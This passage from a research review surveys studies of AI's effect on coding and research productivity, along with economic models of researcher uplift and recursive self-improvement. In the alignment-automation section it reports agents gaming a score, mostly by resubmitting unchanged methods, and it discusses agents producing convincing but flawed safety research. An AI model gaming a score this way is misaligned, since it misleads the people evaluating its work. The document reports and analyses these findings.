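| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

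AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge, even after adjusting for size. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay seems to come from reviewers being busier or finding the code harder to read, not from worse code.

He and colleagues report that merge and revert rates held steady. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of all pull requests, but the share that was merged fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is also a weak measure of quality when the reviewers have changed, because more lenient reviewers approve more. He and colleagues could not count the bugs that users encountered or judge how hard the code will be to maintain, and they claim only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

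Outside companies, people can avoid the review bottleneck by skipping review. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. If skipping review lets faults through, someone has to find and repair them later.

### Why the three studies disagree, and whether time will help

The doubling of pull requests at He and colleagues' company is consistent with the 20% rise in releases, because a pull request is only a step toward a release. Demirer and colleagues also found a large rise in pull requests, 65% with sync agents, and the gain shrank mostly between pull requests and releases. He and colleagues did not measure releases. They did find that pull requests for new features rose 2.1-fold per developer, which suggests that the extra work was not just maintenance. However, a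 feature may need several pull requests, and customers may never use it.

The studies' settings also differ. The company studied by He and colleagues placed no limit on spending for AI tools, and by April 2026 its developers used about 20 times as much Claude Code, measured by cost, as in July 2025. Much of its code was new. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer repositories but by only 12% in those from before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This agrees with METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed people down on old projects they knew well. He and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound on what companies can expect. Chen and Stratton's study, which covers hundreds of firms, is a better guide to what an ordinary employer can expect. Demirer and colleagues' sample includes many people who code only occasionally.

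Those who argue for larger gains reply that organisations need time to adapt. A study by He and colleagues compares AI with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work. In their data, developers gained about 12% on first adopting AI, 51% after three months and 99% after nine. Demirer and colleagues followed people for only 30 weeks, and the effect on releases was still growing during that time, so their 20% estimate may be too low for the long run.

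The growth might also have come mostly from better models, not learning. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, Demirer and colleagues found that the gain fell and settled, then jumped after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the study, had no such rise, although they had just as long to learn. Each new model arrived while people were also using AI more, so He and colleagues could not separate the two causes. If better models are the cause, the next model may raise output, but waiting for companies to reorganise will not do so by itself.

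At the company with the 2× target, adaptation has so far meant having people read less of the code to keep pull requests moving. The records end too soon to show how well the unread code holds up, so it's unclear whether the gain will last.

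## Studies of research work itself

More code speeds up research only if coding was holding it back, and few studies observe research directly. Programming is easier to study in experiments. Becker and colleagues could time their developers because each task was listed beforehand and ended when a reviewer accepted the code. A researcher starts with a question and may not know for months which experiments will help, whether the answer will matter or when the work is finished. Even in AI research, where experiments run on computers, researchers must manage ambiguous goals and wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

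Most evidence on researchers' gains is therefore self-reported, such as the answers to METR's survey. Writers who want a measured figure tend to take one from studies of other kinds of work. For example, *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper about handing research tasks to agents, illustrates the possible gain with the 2022 Copilot experiment and a study that found a 14% rise in productivity among customer-support workers.

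### Experiments with a set research task

Checking whether a paper's code and data reproduce its published results is a part of research that does have a clear end. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomized experiment on this task with 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences. People working with an AI agent took less than half as long as people working without one. A fifth of the attempts without AI hit the three-hour limit unfinished, so the real gain is probably larger than measured. But only five people did the work, and all five were among the study's authors. The task is also unusually favourable, because people can check their results against the published numbers.

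*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce social-science papers and looked for errors in them. It compared people working without AI, people using ChatGPT, and ChatGPT working with little human oversight. Teams using ChatGPT reproduced about as many results as teams without it (91% versus 94%) but found significantly fewer major errors. If AI makes checking quicker but leads people to overlook mistakes, the time saved overstates the gain. These teams used a chatbot rather than an agent, so the experiment doesn't contradict the twofold speed-up, but it is a reason to ask how many errors the faster checkers missed.

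There is one large randomized trial of AI assistance in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either internet access alone or internet access and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

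The trial is weak evidence about working scientists. Most participants were undergraduates, and beginners have to master basic techniques by hand, which a chatbot can describe but not perform. Experts already have those skills and spend more of their time choosing experiments, analysing data and writing. AI might help them much more with that work, or it might add little to what they know. Only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect even on beginners.

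### Agents on unanswered research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can carry out a whole research project. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public, so it could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model that makes predictions from tables was built to handle. The agent had six days for each question, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for computing and full web access.

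The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. They distrust ordinary peer review as a test because it is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones. The original authors had spent months on the research question and could tell whether an agent had made progress.

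The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering was not the problem, as the agents repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts without help. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents showed poor judgement. Their early hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent with the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human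 graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the first agents' software had limited their performance. The new agent found a real dataset, whereas its predecessor had mostly used artificial ones, but it spent all its money in just over two days and again produced no new contribution.

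The study used only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited what Fable 5 can do in AI research. Fixing these problems would probably not have raised a score of 1 or 2 to an acceptance, but the next generation of models might do better.

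The study measures what agents do alone, not how much they help researchers. A researcher who checked the agent's work after five hours and asked for a larger dataset might have got much more from it. Anthropic's staff work with Claude in this way, so the 76% success rate on their most open-ended tasks, as judged by Claude, doesn't contradict the two rejections. The study also gives no speed-up factor, because nobody measured what share of a project is engineering or how much of the researcher's time agents would save on it.

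Kirgis and colleagues are also unsure how much AI progress depends on answering open-ended questions. Much of it may come from raising a known score, and agents are far better at that.

### Alignment research with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents alignment problems of this second kind. They chose ten forms of model misbehaviour that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme.

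For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier work and the results so far, proposed a training method and wrote it up. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They could not use benchmark data or have a stronger model produce the training examples.

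The score starts from the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark:

share = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has made half of the possible gain, so its share is 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares on three to five benchmarks, so a method has to improve the model on every benchmark to score above 0. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

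For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvement also carried over to larger models. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and brought it to 65% on a combined alignment score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

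Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people for seven of the failures. Contributors had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the agents and the people worked under very different conditions.

| | Human researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
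| Methods scored for each failure | About four | About 150 |
| Chance to learn from results | None | After every attempt |
| Time | Up to 8 hours to develop an idea | 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea |
| Cost per hour | $150 | About $4 for each agent, not counting GPUs |

For this reason Chen and colleagues say they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". Picking the best of many noisy scores also favours the agents. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with about one for the best of four. Their success on the unseen benchmark shows that the agents' gains weren't all luck, but their lead over the human ideas is probably smaller than it looks. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for harm to other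 abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours.

The study didn't measure how long people need, so the time row of the table doesn't show whether agents are faster. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' 6.4 hours include training and feedback, and with five agents they amount to 32 hours of agent work. Neither figure includes the time people spent choosing the failures, checking the benchmarks and building the system. Measuring how much time agents save would require giving researchers the same benchmarks and GPUs, letting them revise their methods, and timing how long they take to reach a fixed score with and without agents.

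The study shows that once people have defined such a problem well, agents can take over the search for a solution. Human guidance made no measurable difference at that stage. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, though the agents in both groups had read the same survey of human research. Relying on a score also gives agents a way to cheat. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score.

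Much alignment research has no numerical measure of success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that it includes important tasks with vague goals, where people struggle to tell good work from bad. Agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, leading people to wrongly conclude that a model is safe. If they are right, measures of speed would be most misleading on these tasks, because work with a hidden error takes no longer to finish than sound work.

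There seems to be no controlled measurement of how much faster human alignment researchers work with AI. METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script comes closest, but it covered one engineering task and compared two AI models. Claims that AI has sped up alignment research are therefore based on self-reports, company figures that cover research in general, and scored tasks like these.

### Counting scientists' papers

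Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before peer review. The preprints appeared between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics, computer science and other fields; bioRxiv, for biology; and SSRN, for the social sciences, law and humanities. To detect AI use, the researchers compared the wording of each abstract with human-written abstracts from before ChatGPT and with versions of those abstracts rewritten by an OpenAI model. They counted authors as AI adopters from the month of their first paper flagged as AI-assisted.

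Authors who adopted AI posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia (43% to 89%) and smallest for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (24% to 46%). This pattern suggests that much of the gain came from help with writing English, which is only one part of research.

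Kusumegi and colleagues also found that good prose has become a less reliable sign of good work. Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Readers can therefore no longer use polished writing as a shortcut for judging a paper, though the findings don't show that the average paper got worse.

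The size of the rise is in dispute. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet argue in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) that the method of dating adoption would create a rise even if AI did nothing. Suppose a detector flags a random 10% of papers, and an author's first flag counts as adoption. A first flag is more likely in a month with several papers than in a month with one, so "adoption" tends to fall in busy months. The month before contains no flagged paper by definition, so it tends to be quiet. If papers appear at a steady random rate, output in that quiet month averages 10% below normal, and the return to normal looks like a gain of 11%. Renault and colleagues found a similar false rise in the real records when they flagged papers at random or by neutral keywords, and when they used only data from before ChatGPT.

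In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues set the random flags to appear as often as the detector's real ones, since the false rise depends on that rate. The measured rise was still substantially larger than the false one. Some association is therefore probably real, but 36% to 60% is likely too high. Kusumegi and colleagues had warned from the start that their design could not establish cause. Authors may, for example, turn to AI when they already have several papers to write up.

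Other studies look at where the extra papers are published. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), which covers the social and behavioural sciences, estimates a sharp rise in peer-reviewed publications after ChatGPT's release and a much smaller effect on the standing of the journals they appeared in. The additional papers were not confined to lower-ranked journals, which suggests that they were not all of low quality.

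Hao, Xu and colleagues report a much larger multiple in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). Across 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. The data cover several eras of AI, including the decades before chatbots. Scientists who adopted AI may already have had more money, data or collaborators, and this selection effect could be very large. They also found that AI-assisted work clusters in areas rich in data and prompts less follow-up research, so science as a whole may cover less ground even as individual careers benefit. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable, linking AI use to more novel and more cited papers, but the benefit depends on how researchers use AI, and the measures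 of novelty are indirect.

Even a perfect estimate of extra papers would be a weak measure of research pace, because it gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one, and AI has reduced the effort of writing more than the effort of finding something out. Kirgis and colleagues' agents each wrote a full paper in six days. Experts on the two research questions thought the papers should be rejected, but posting them online would still have added two to a count of preprints. Researchers can also split one finding into several papers, as programmers can split a pull request. Citations correct for some of this but take years to accumulate.

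*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the case against counting papers is older than AI. The counts are also out of date, since Kusumegi and colleagues' data stop in June 2024, before agents could run experiments. In mathematics, the share of preprints whose authors disclosed substantial use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in the first twenty days of August. Part of that increase could come from a greater willingness to disclose, but studies of 2023 and 2024 provide little evidence of what these authors gained.

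### The preprint that MIT disowned

For about six months, the field seemed to have the evidence it lacked on how AI affects what a research organisation discovers and develops, rather than how many papers it writes or how fast its staff feel they work. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. He claimed that teams using the tool discovered 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations (The Decoder, 2025).

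According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, The Economist and The Wall Street Journal cited the preprint, two leading MIT economists praised it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congress's research service referred to it, all before any journal had published it.

On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in Toner-Rodgers's preprint or in the truth of the research. It asked arXiv to mark the preprint as withdrawn and contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted it. MIT said that student privacy law prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review, and that he was no longer at the university.

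The announcement is not evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists. It leaves what is known as it was before the preprint appeared in November 2024, but reports and forecasts written between then and the announcement may still contain the preprint's numbers. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists whom the preprint acknowledges in a footnote, said they were speaking out because the preprint was influencing projections about AI's effects on science.

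## From more code to faster research: the economic models

No controlled study has measured how much faster an AI company's researchers work with AI, but Anthropic tracks how much code it merges. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used economic models to estimate researcher uplift from the company's eightfold rise in merged code. His central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is 2.5x, though others at METR disagree with him. His definition of uplift, the same strict one Redwood Research uses, covers meetings and thinking as well as coding.

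### From eight times the code to 2.83 times the research

Kwa's simplest model treats research output as a product of code and everything else a researcher does, such as planning experiments and writing. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1−*β*)

The exponent *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If code output rises by a factor *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, researcher uplift *U* is

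*U* = *M*^*β*

Kwa sets *β* at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. With *M* = 8, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

METR used the same square-root formula for its engineer who writes documents and pull requests. Suppose a researcher codes for four hours of an eight-hour day, both before and after AI makes coding eight times as fast. The old day's work would now take 4.5 hours, so uplift on old tasks is 1.78x. The new day's work would have taken 36 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 4.5x. The formula's estimate of 2.83x lies between the two, as Cunningham and Whitfill's inequality requires.

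### Why the elasticity hardly matters at eightfold

The square-root formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, which means that researchers keep spending half their time on each. Kwa also considers other values of the elasticity, *σ*. When *σ* is below 1, extra code is worth little without more thinking to go with it, so researchers move hours away from coding. When *σ* is above 1, code can stand in for other work more easily, and they move hours towards coding. The general formula is

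*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

where *g* is the speed-up per hour of coding. Kwa doesn't know *g*, but he can work it out from the code count. Code output rises by *g* times the change in coding hours. In this model, a researcher who divides time in the best way changes those hours by a factor of *g*^(*σ*−1)/*U*^(*σ*−1). Multiplying the two gives

*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ*−1)

With *M* fixed at 8, the two equations determine *g* and *U* for each value of *σ*:

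| Elasticity *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding, *g* | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift, *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* attributes the narrow range of *U* to two effects that nearly cancel. At *σ* = 0.5, for example, the researcher codes for only 1.4 hours a day, so coding has to be 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. The remaining 6.6 hours yield 1.66 times as much other work as before. At this elasticity, total output is the harmonic mean of the two factors, 2/(1/8 + 1/1.66), or 2.75.

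At *σ* = 2, the researcher codes for 6.6 hours, and a speed-up of 4.8x is enough. Other work falls to about a third of its old level, but code replaces much of it, and output still rises to 2.91 times what it was. So a large speed-up with code of limited use gives nearly the same uplift as a smaller speed-up with very useful code.

The cancellation is a coincidence, since 8 happens to be close to the value of *M* at which it works best, about 7.4 (the square of *e*, the base of natural logarithms). If Anthropic's code output had risen twentyfold, the same formulas would give from 3.4x at *σ* = 0.5 to 6.0x at *σ* = 2. Kwa points out that code output is probably growing exponentially and may already have passed tenfold by the end of June. As it grows, the elasticity will matter more and the code count will be a less reliable guide to uplift.

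### Code that matters less

These formulas treat every line of code as equally valuable, but AI may help most with the least valuable code, such as a script for a quick plot. Kwa therefore splits coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work. He assumes that the two are hard to substitute for one another and that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, writing eight times as many lines implies that low-stakes coding is 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast, which gives a researcher uplift of 2.49x.

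The estimate ranges from 2.33x, if 90% of coding time went to low-stakes code before AI, to 2.66x, if 30% did. Kwa rules out shares below 30% or above 90%. A lower share would require a speed-up of more than 45x on low-stakes code. A higher share would mean that researchers had spent almost all their coding time on low-stakes code, even though AI companies do a lot of code review and large experiments.

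The cube root is a guess, and a more pessimistic one would lower the result. If AI gave no help with high-stakes code, and high-stakes and low-stakes code had each taken half the coding time, uplift would be 1.78x. Low-stakes coding would then have to be 64 times as fast. Kwa considers such an extreme split implausible because researchers now write very little code by hand.

### Testing the other assumptions

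The choice of *β* has a much larger effect than the choice of *σ*. Kwa keeps *β* at one half, but says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The table varies *β* using *U* = *M*^*β*, the general form of the square-root formula. The last column uses the 4.4-fold rise that remains after Kwa's rough correction for longer AI-written code.

| Share of time spent coding before AI, *β* | Uplift if useful code rose 8x | Uplift if it rose 4.4x |
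|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 33% | 2.0x | 1.6x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 2.1x |
| 70% | 4.3x | 2.8x |

Even if every new line is as good as an old one, uplift exceeds 2x only if coding took up more than a third of the working week before AI. Bain's figure for software work in general, 25% to 35%, gives an uplift of 1.7x to 2.1x. Researchers at an AI company may well have spent more of their time coding. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how its staff divided their time before AI, which would be more informative than a more precise line count.

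Longer code has a similar effect. Kwa's range falls to 1.84–2.08x with the split into low-stakes and high-stakes code and the 4.4-fold rise. Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's 2025 trial, thinks that AI code might be 1.5 times as long for the same function and that perhaps half of what remains has very little value. Under those assumptions, useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold, and the square-root formula gives 1.6x. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2x is plausible, but he objects to changing one's mind so much because of a single metric.

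Kwa thinks his model already allows for some barely useful code, because at low values of *σ* each extra line is worth much less than the last. He also gives a lower limit for its value. If AI makes someone less than 25 times as fast at a marginal task, and the person still chooses to do it, then code that would take 25 hours by hand must be worth at least one hour of ordinary work, or 4% of the value of normal code. This very low limit applies only if people choose their tasks well.

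Researchers may not divide their time well between coding and other work, since coding with agents is fun. Suppose a researcher who used to code for half the day now codes for three quarters of it, and each hour yields 5.3 times as much code. Code output has risen eightfold, but other work has halved, so Kwa's formula gives an uplift of √(8 × 0.5), or 2x. An estimate based only on the code count would be 2.83x. Kwa expects poor time allocation to have a secondary effect, but METR's 2025 trial gives reason to doubt this, because its participants kept using tools that slowed them down. The model also attributes the whole eightfold rise to AI, although Anthropic's staff, tools and projects changed too.

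But Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, his estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the company's March poll may include such help. Together, these adjustments make 1.5x to 3x a reasonable range, with the lower half more likely if coding took up less than half of the working week.

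### A lower elasticity from GitHub

Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to argue that *σ* is at least 0.5. If it were lower, researchers would have to code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time coding, and he finds neither believable. If *σ* were zero, each piece of code would need a fixed amount of other work, so researchers who used to spend half the week coding could at most double their code output.

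This argument assumes that researchers don't write wasteful code. A commenter on Kwa's LessWrong note pointed out that the limit holds only if people shift their time to whatever advances the research most. Someone writing code for fun could produce eight times as much at any elasticity.

Kwa's *σ* and the much lower figure that Demirer and colleagues estimated from GitHub data, 0.25, could both be correct because they measure different things. The GitHub figure describes how well the output of one stage of software production can replace human effort at the next, while Kwa's *σ* describes how well a researcher's code can replace the rest of that researcher's work. The populations also differ, and only Kwa's researchers move their hours to where they are most useful.

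If 0.25 held for research, the eightfold rise would be hard to explain as useful work. In Kwa's model, researchers would have to code about 270 times as fast and spend only seven minutes of an eight-hour day coding. A more believable tenfold speed-up would only triple their code output, so most of the lines counted would have to be padding or code that wasn't worth writing.

Uplift would then depend on what researchers do with the hours that AI frees. If they spent those hours on other work, a tenfold speed-up in coding would double their output, but no speed-up could raise it more than 2.5-fold. If they kept coding for half the day, eight times as much code would raise their output by only 26%. Chen and Stratton's data on software engineers are discouraging because they suggest that AI assistance may not reduce coding work.

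### From researcher uplift to research pace

To get from researcher uplift to research pace, Kwa uses the rule in Redwood Research's post about Anthropic's fourfold gain, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote. With labour standing for researchers' speed and compute for the computing power available for experiments, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that doubling both inputs would double the pace. He intends the rule for increases of less than about thirtyfold and sets aside the possibility that new ideas become harder to find.

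If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83x multiplies the pace by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.5x. Kwa compares this doubling with the one Anthropic uses as a risk threshold, but that threshold concerns AI progress as a whole, which also depends on larger training runs. An uplift of 2.83x speeds up overall progress only about 1.5 times, and doubling its pace requires Greenblatt's 5.3x. Greenblatt believes a doubling would require about 8x under another public model, by the AI Futures Project.

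Greenblatt's own estimates of the current speed-up are lower than Kwa's. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written at the start of April, he guessed that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive, up from 1.4 times in January. He put the speed-up of AI progress at only 1.15x to 1.2x, because engineering is only part of the labour and labour is only one input. The rule gives a similar figure: even if all research work were 1.6 times as fast, overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt doesn't argue for these numbers in detail and calls some of the post's claims highly speculative.

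He also thought that people estimating how long their current work would take without AI might say 3 to 20 times as long. Those estimates measure uplift on new tasks, and the gap between them and 1.6x is another reason to adjust staff polls before using them in the rule.

The form of the rule is also uncertain, since it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to estimate that elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, labour and compute are substitutes. In a model that accounts for the growing scale of the most advanced systems, and so of the experiments needed to improve them, the two are complements.

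The elasticity makes little difference for an uplift near Kwa's estimate. With Greenblatt's weights and compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83x raises the pace of algorithmic progress to 1.55x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.89x at an elasticity of 2. But doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.1x at an elasticity of 2 and 11x at 0.5. At 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could raise the pace only 2.2-fold. Forecasts of very large accelerations therefore depend on the elasticity, which the best available data cannot determine precisely.

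Kwa doesn't find a pace of 1.77x reassuring, partly because compute is tripling every year, which by the rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year on its own. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research input would be 5.1 times as large, but AI's own contribution would only just have reached the threshold. The warning is fair, because the threshold leaves out growth in compute. But progress would not necessarily be five times as fast, because laboratories have needed rapidly growing inputs just to keep up their earlier pace.

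### Whether faster research feeds on itself

Faster research leads to better AI systems, which may speed up research again. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if staff and computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

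- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when the same ability takes less computing power to train. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- **The response of capabilities to better algorithms** is about 6.5. In other words, a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index when algorithms become roughly 15% more efficient.
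- **The response of research effort to capabilities** is how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI gains a point. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on this.

The unknown quantity, the gain in research productivity per point, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Algorithms become about 15% more efficient with each point gained, and when the return to research is 1, research effort has to grow by the same 15% to keep the pace of progress from falling. If AI adds more than that, progress accelerates. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

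Cunningham and colleagues make a rough check starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the measured effect of AI on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over that span, as Anthropic's poll suggests, it rose about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). They conclude that AI progress is probably not currently sustaining its own acceleration. The poll was about Mythos Preview, but the score is for Opus 4.8, so 9% is approximate even if staff answered accurately.

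The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collect puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But the 9% measures people's productivity, and research effort also depends on compute. By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold uplift in productivity raises research effort only 2.15-fold, or about 5% per point, which is below even the lower threshold. With Kwa's 2.83x uplift, research effort rises by less than 4% per point.

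Research effort may also now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, the return to research has fallen and the threshold has risen.

An average over 16 points could hide a recent jump. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because each new generation of models has been more useful for research than the last. They also leave out of this calculation the feedback loop in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips. Whitfill and Cunningham, in a research note for METR (2026), describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

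One reason to expect a shorter one comes from METR's tests of agents on NanoGPT, a small language model whose training people compete to speed up. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents similarly gave up on research questions with much of their budget left.

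AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and further gains in the same process add little. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. They therefore think AI progress may accelerate in narrow, easily tested abilities before broader ones. Much alignment research lacks such tests, so even a strong feedback loop in model training could do little to speed it up.

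Cunningham and colleagues would most like to see a randomized trial of how much more research people do with a more capable AI model. METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script has that design, but it measured the gain on a single engineering task, whereas the input to the economic model is the gain in a laboratory's whole research effort.

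## Which evidence fits which claim about compressed research

A company that claims to have compressed its research can support the claim with a trial, a staff poll or a record of what it achieved. These often give different numbers, and researchers disagree about which should settle the question. Some put controlled measurement first, some give weight to what workers report and do, and some would look only at results. Hardly anyone holds strictly to one of these views, and METR has argued for parts of all three.

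### Trials, workers or results

Trials are useful because people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them can be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Wittig and colleagues found a related pattern across studies of coding assistants, where 81% of results were positive when researchers only described a tendency, compared with 54% when they ran a statistical test. Wittig and colleagues conclude that studies should not treat perceived gains, observed behaviour and tested effects as interchangeable.

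But trials cover only the work that people agree to do without AI, and METR's second trial lost both tasks and developers for that reason. METR thinks trials may also become more expensive, because the extra effort of finishing a task by hand grows as AI improves. It also suspects that developers in its trials chose a mix of tasks somewhere between what they did before AI and what they do now. If so, even a clean result measures neither uplift on old tasks nor uplift on new ones.

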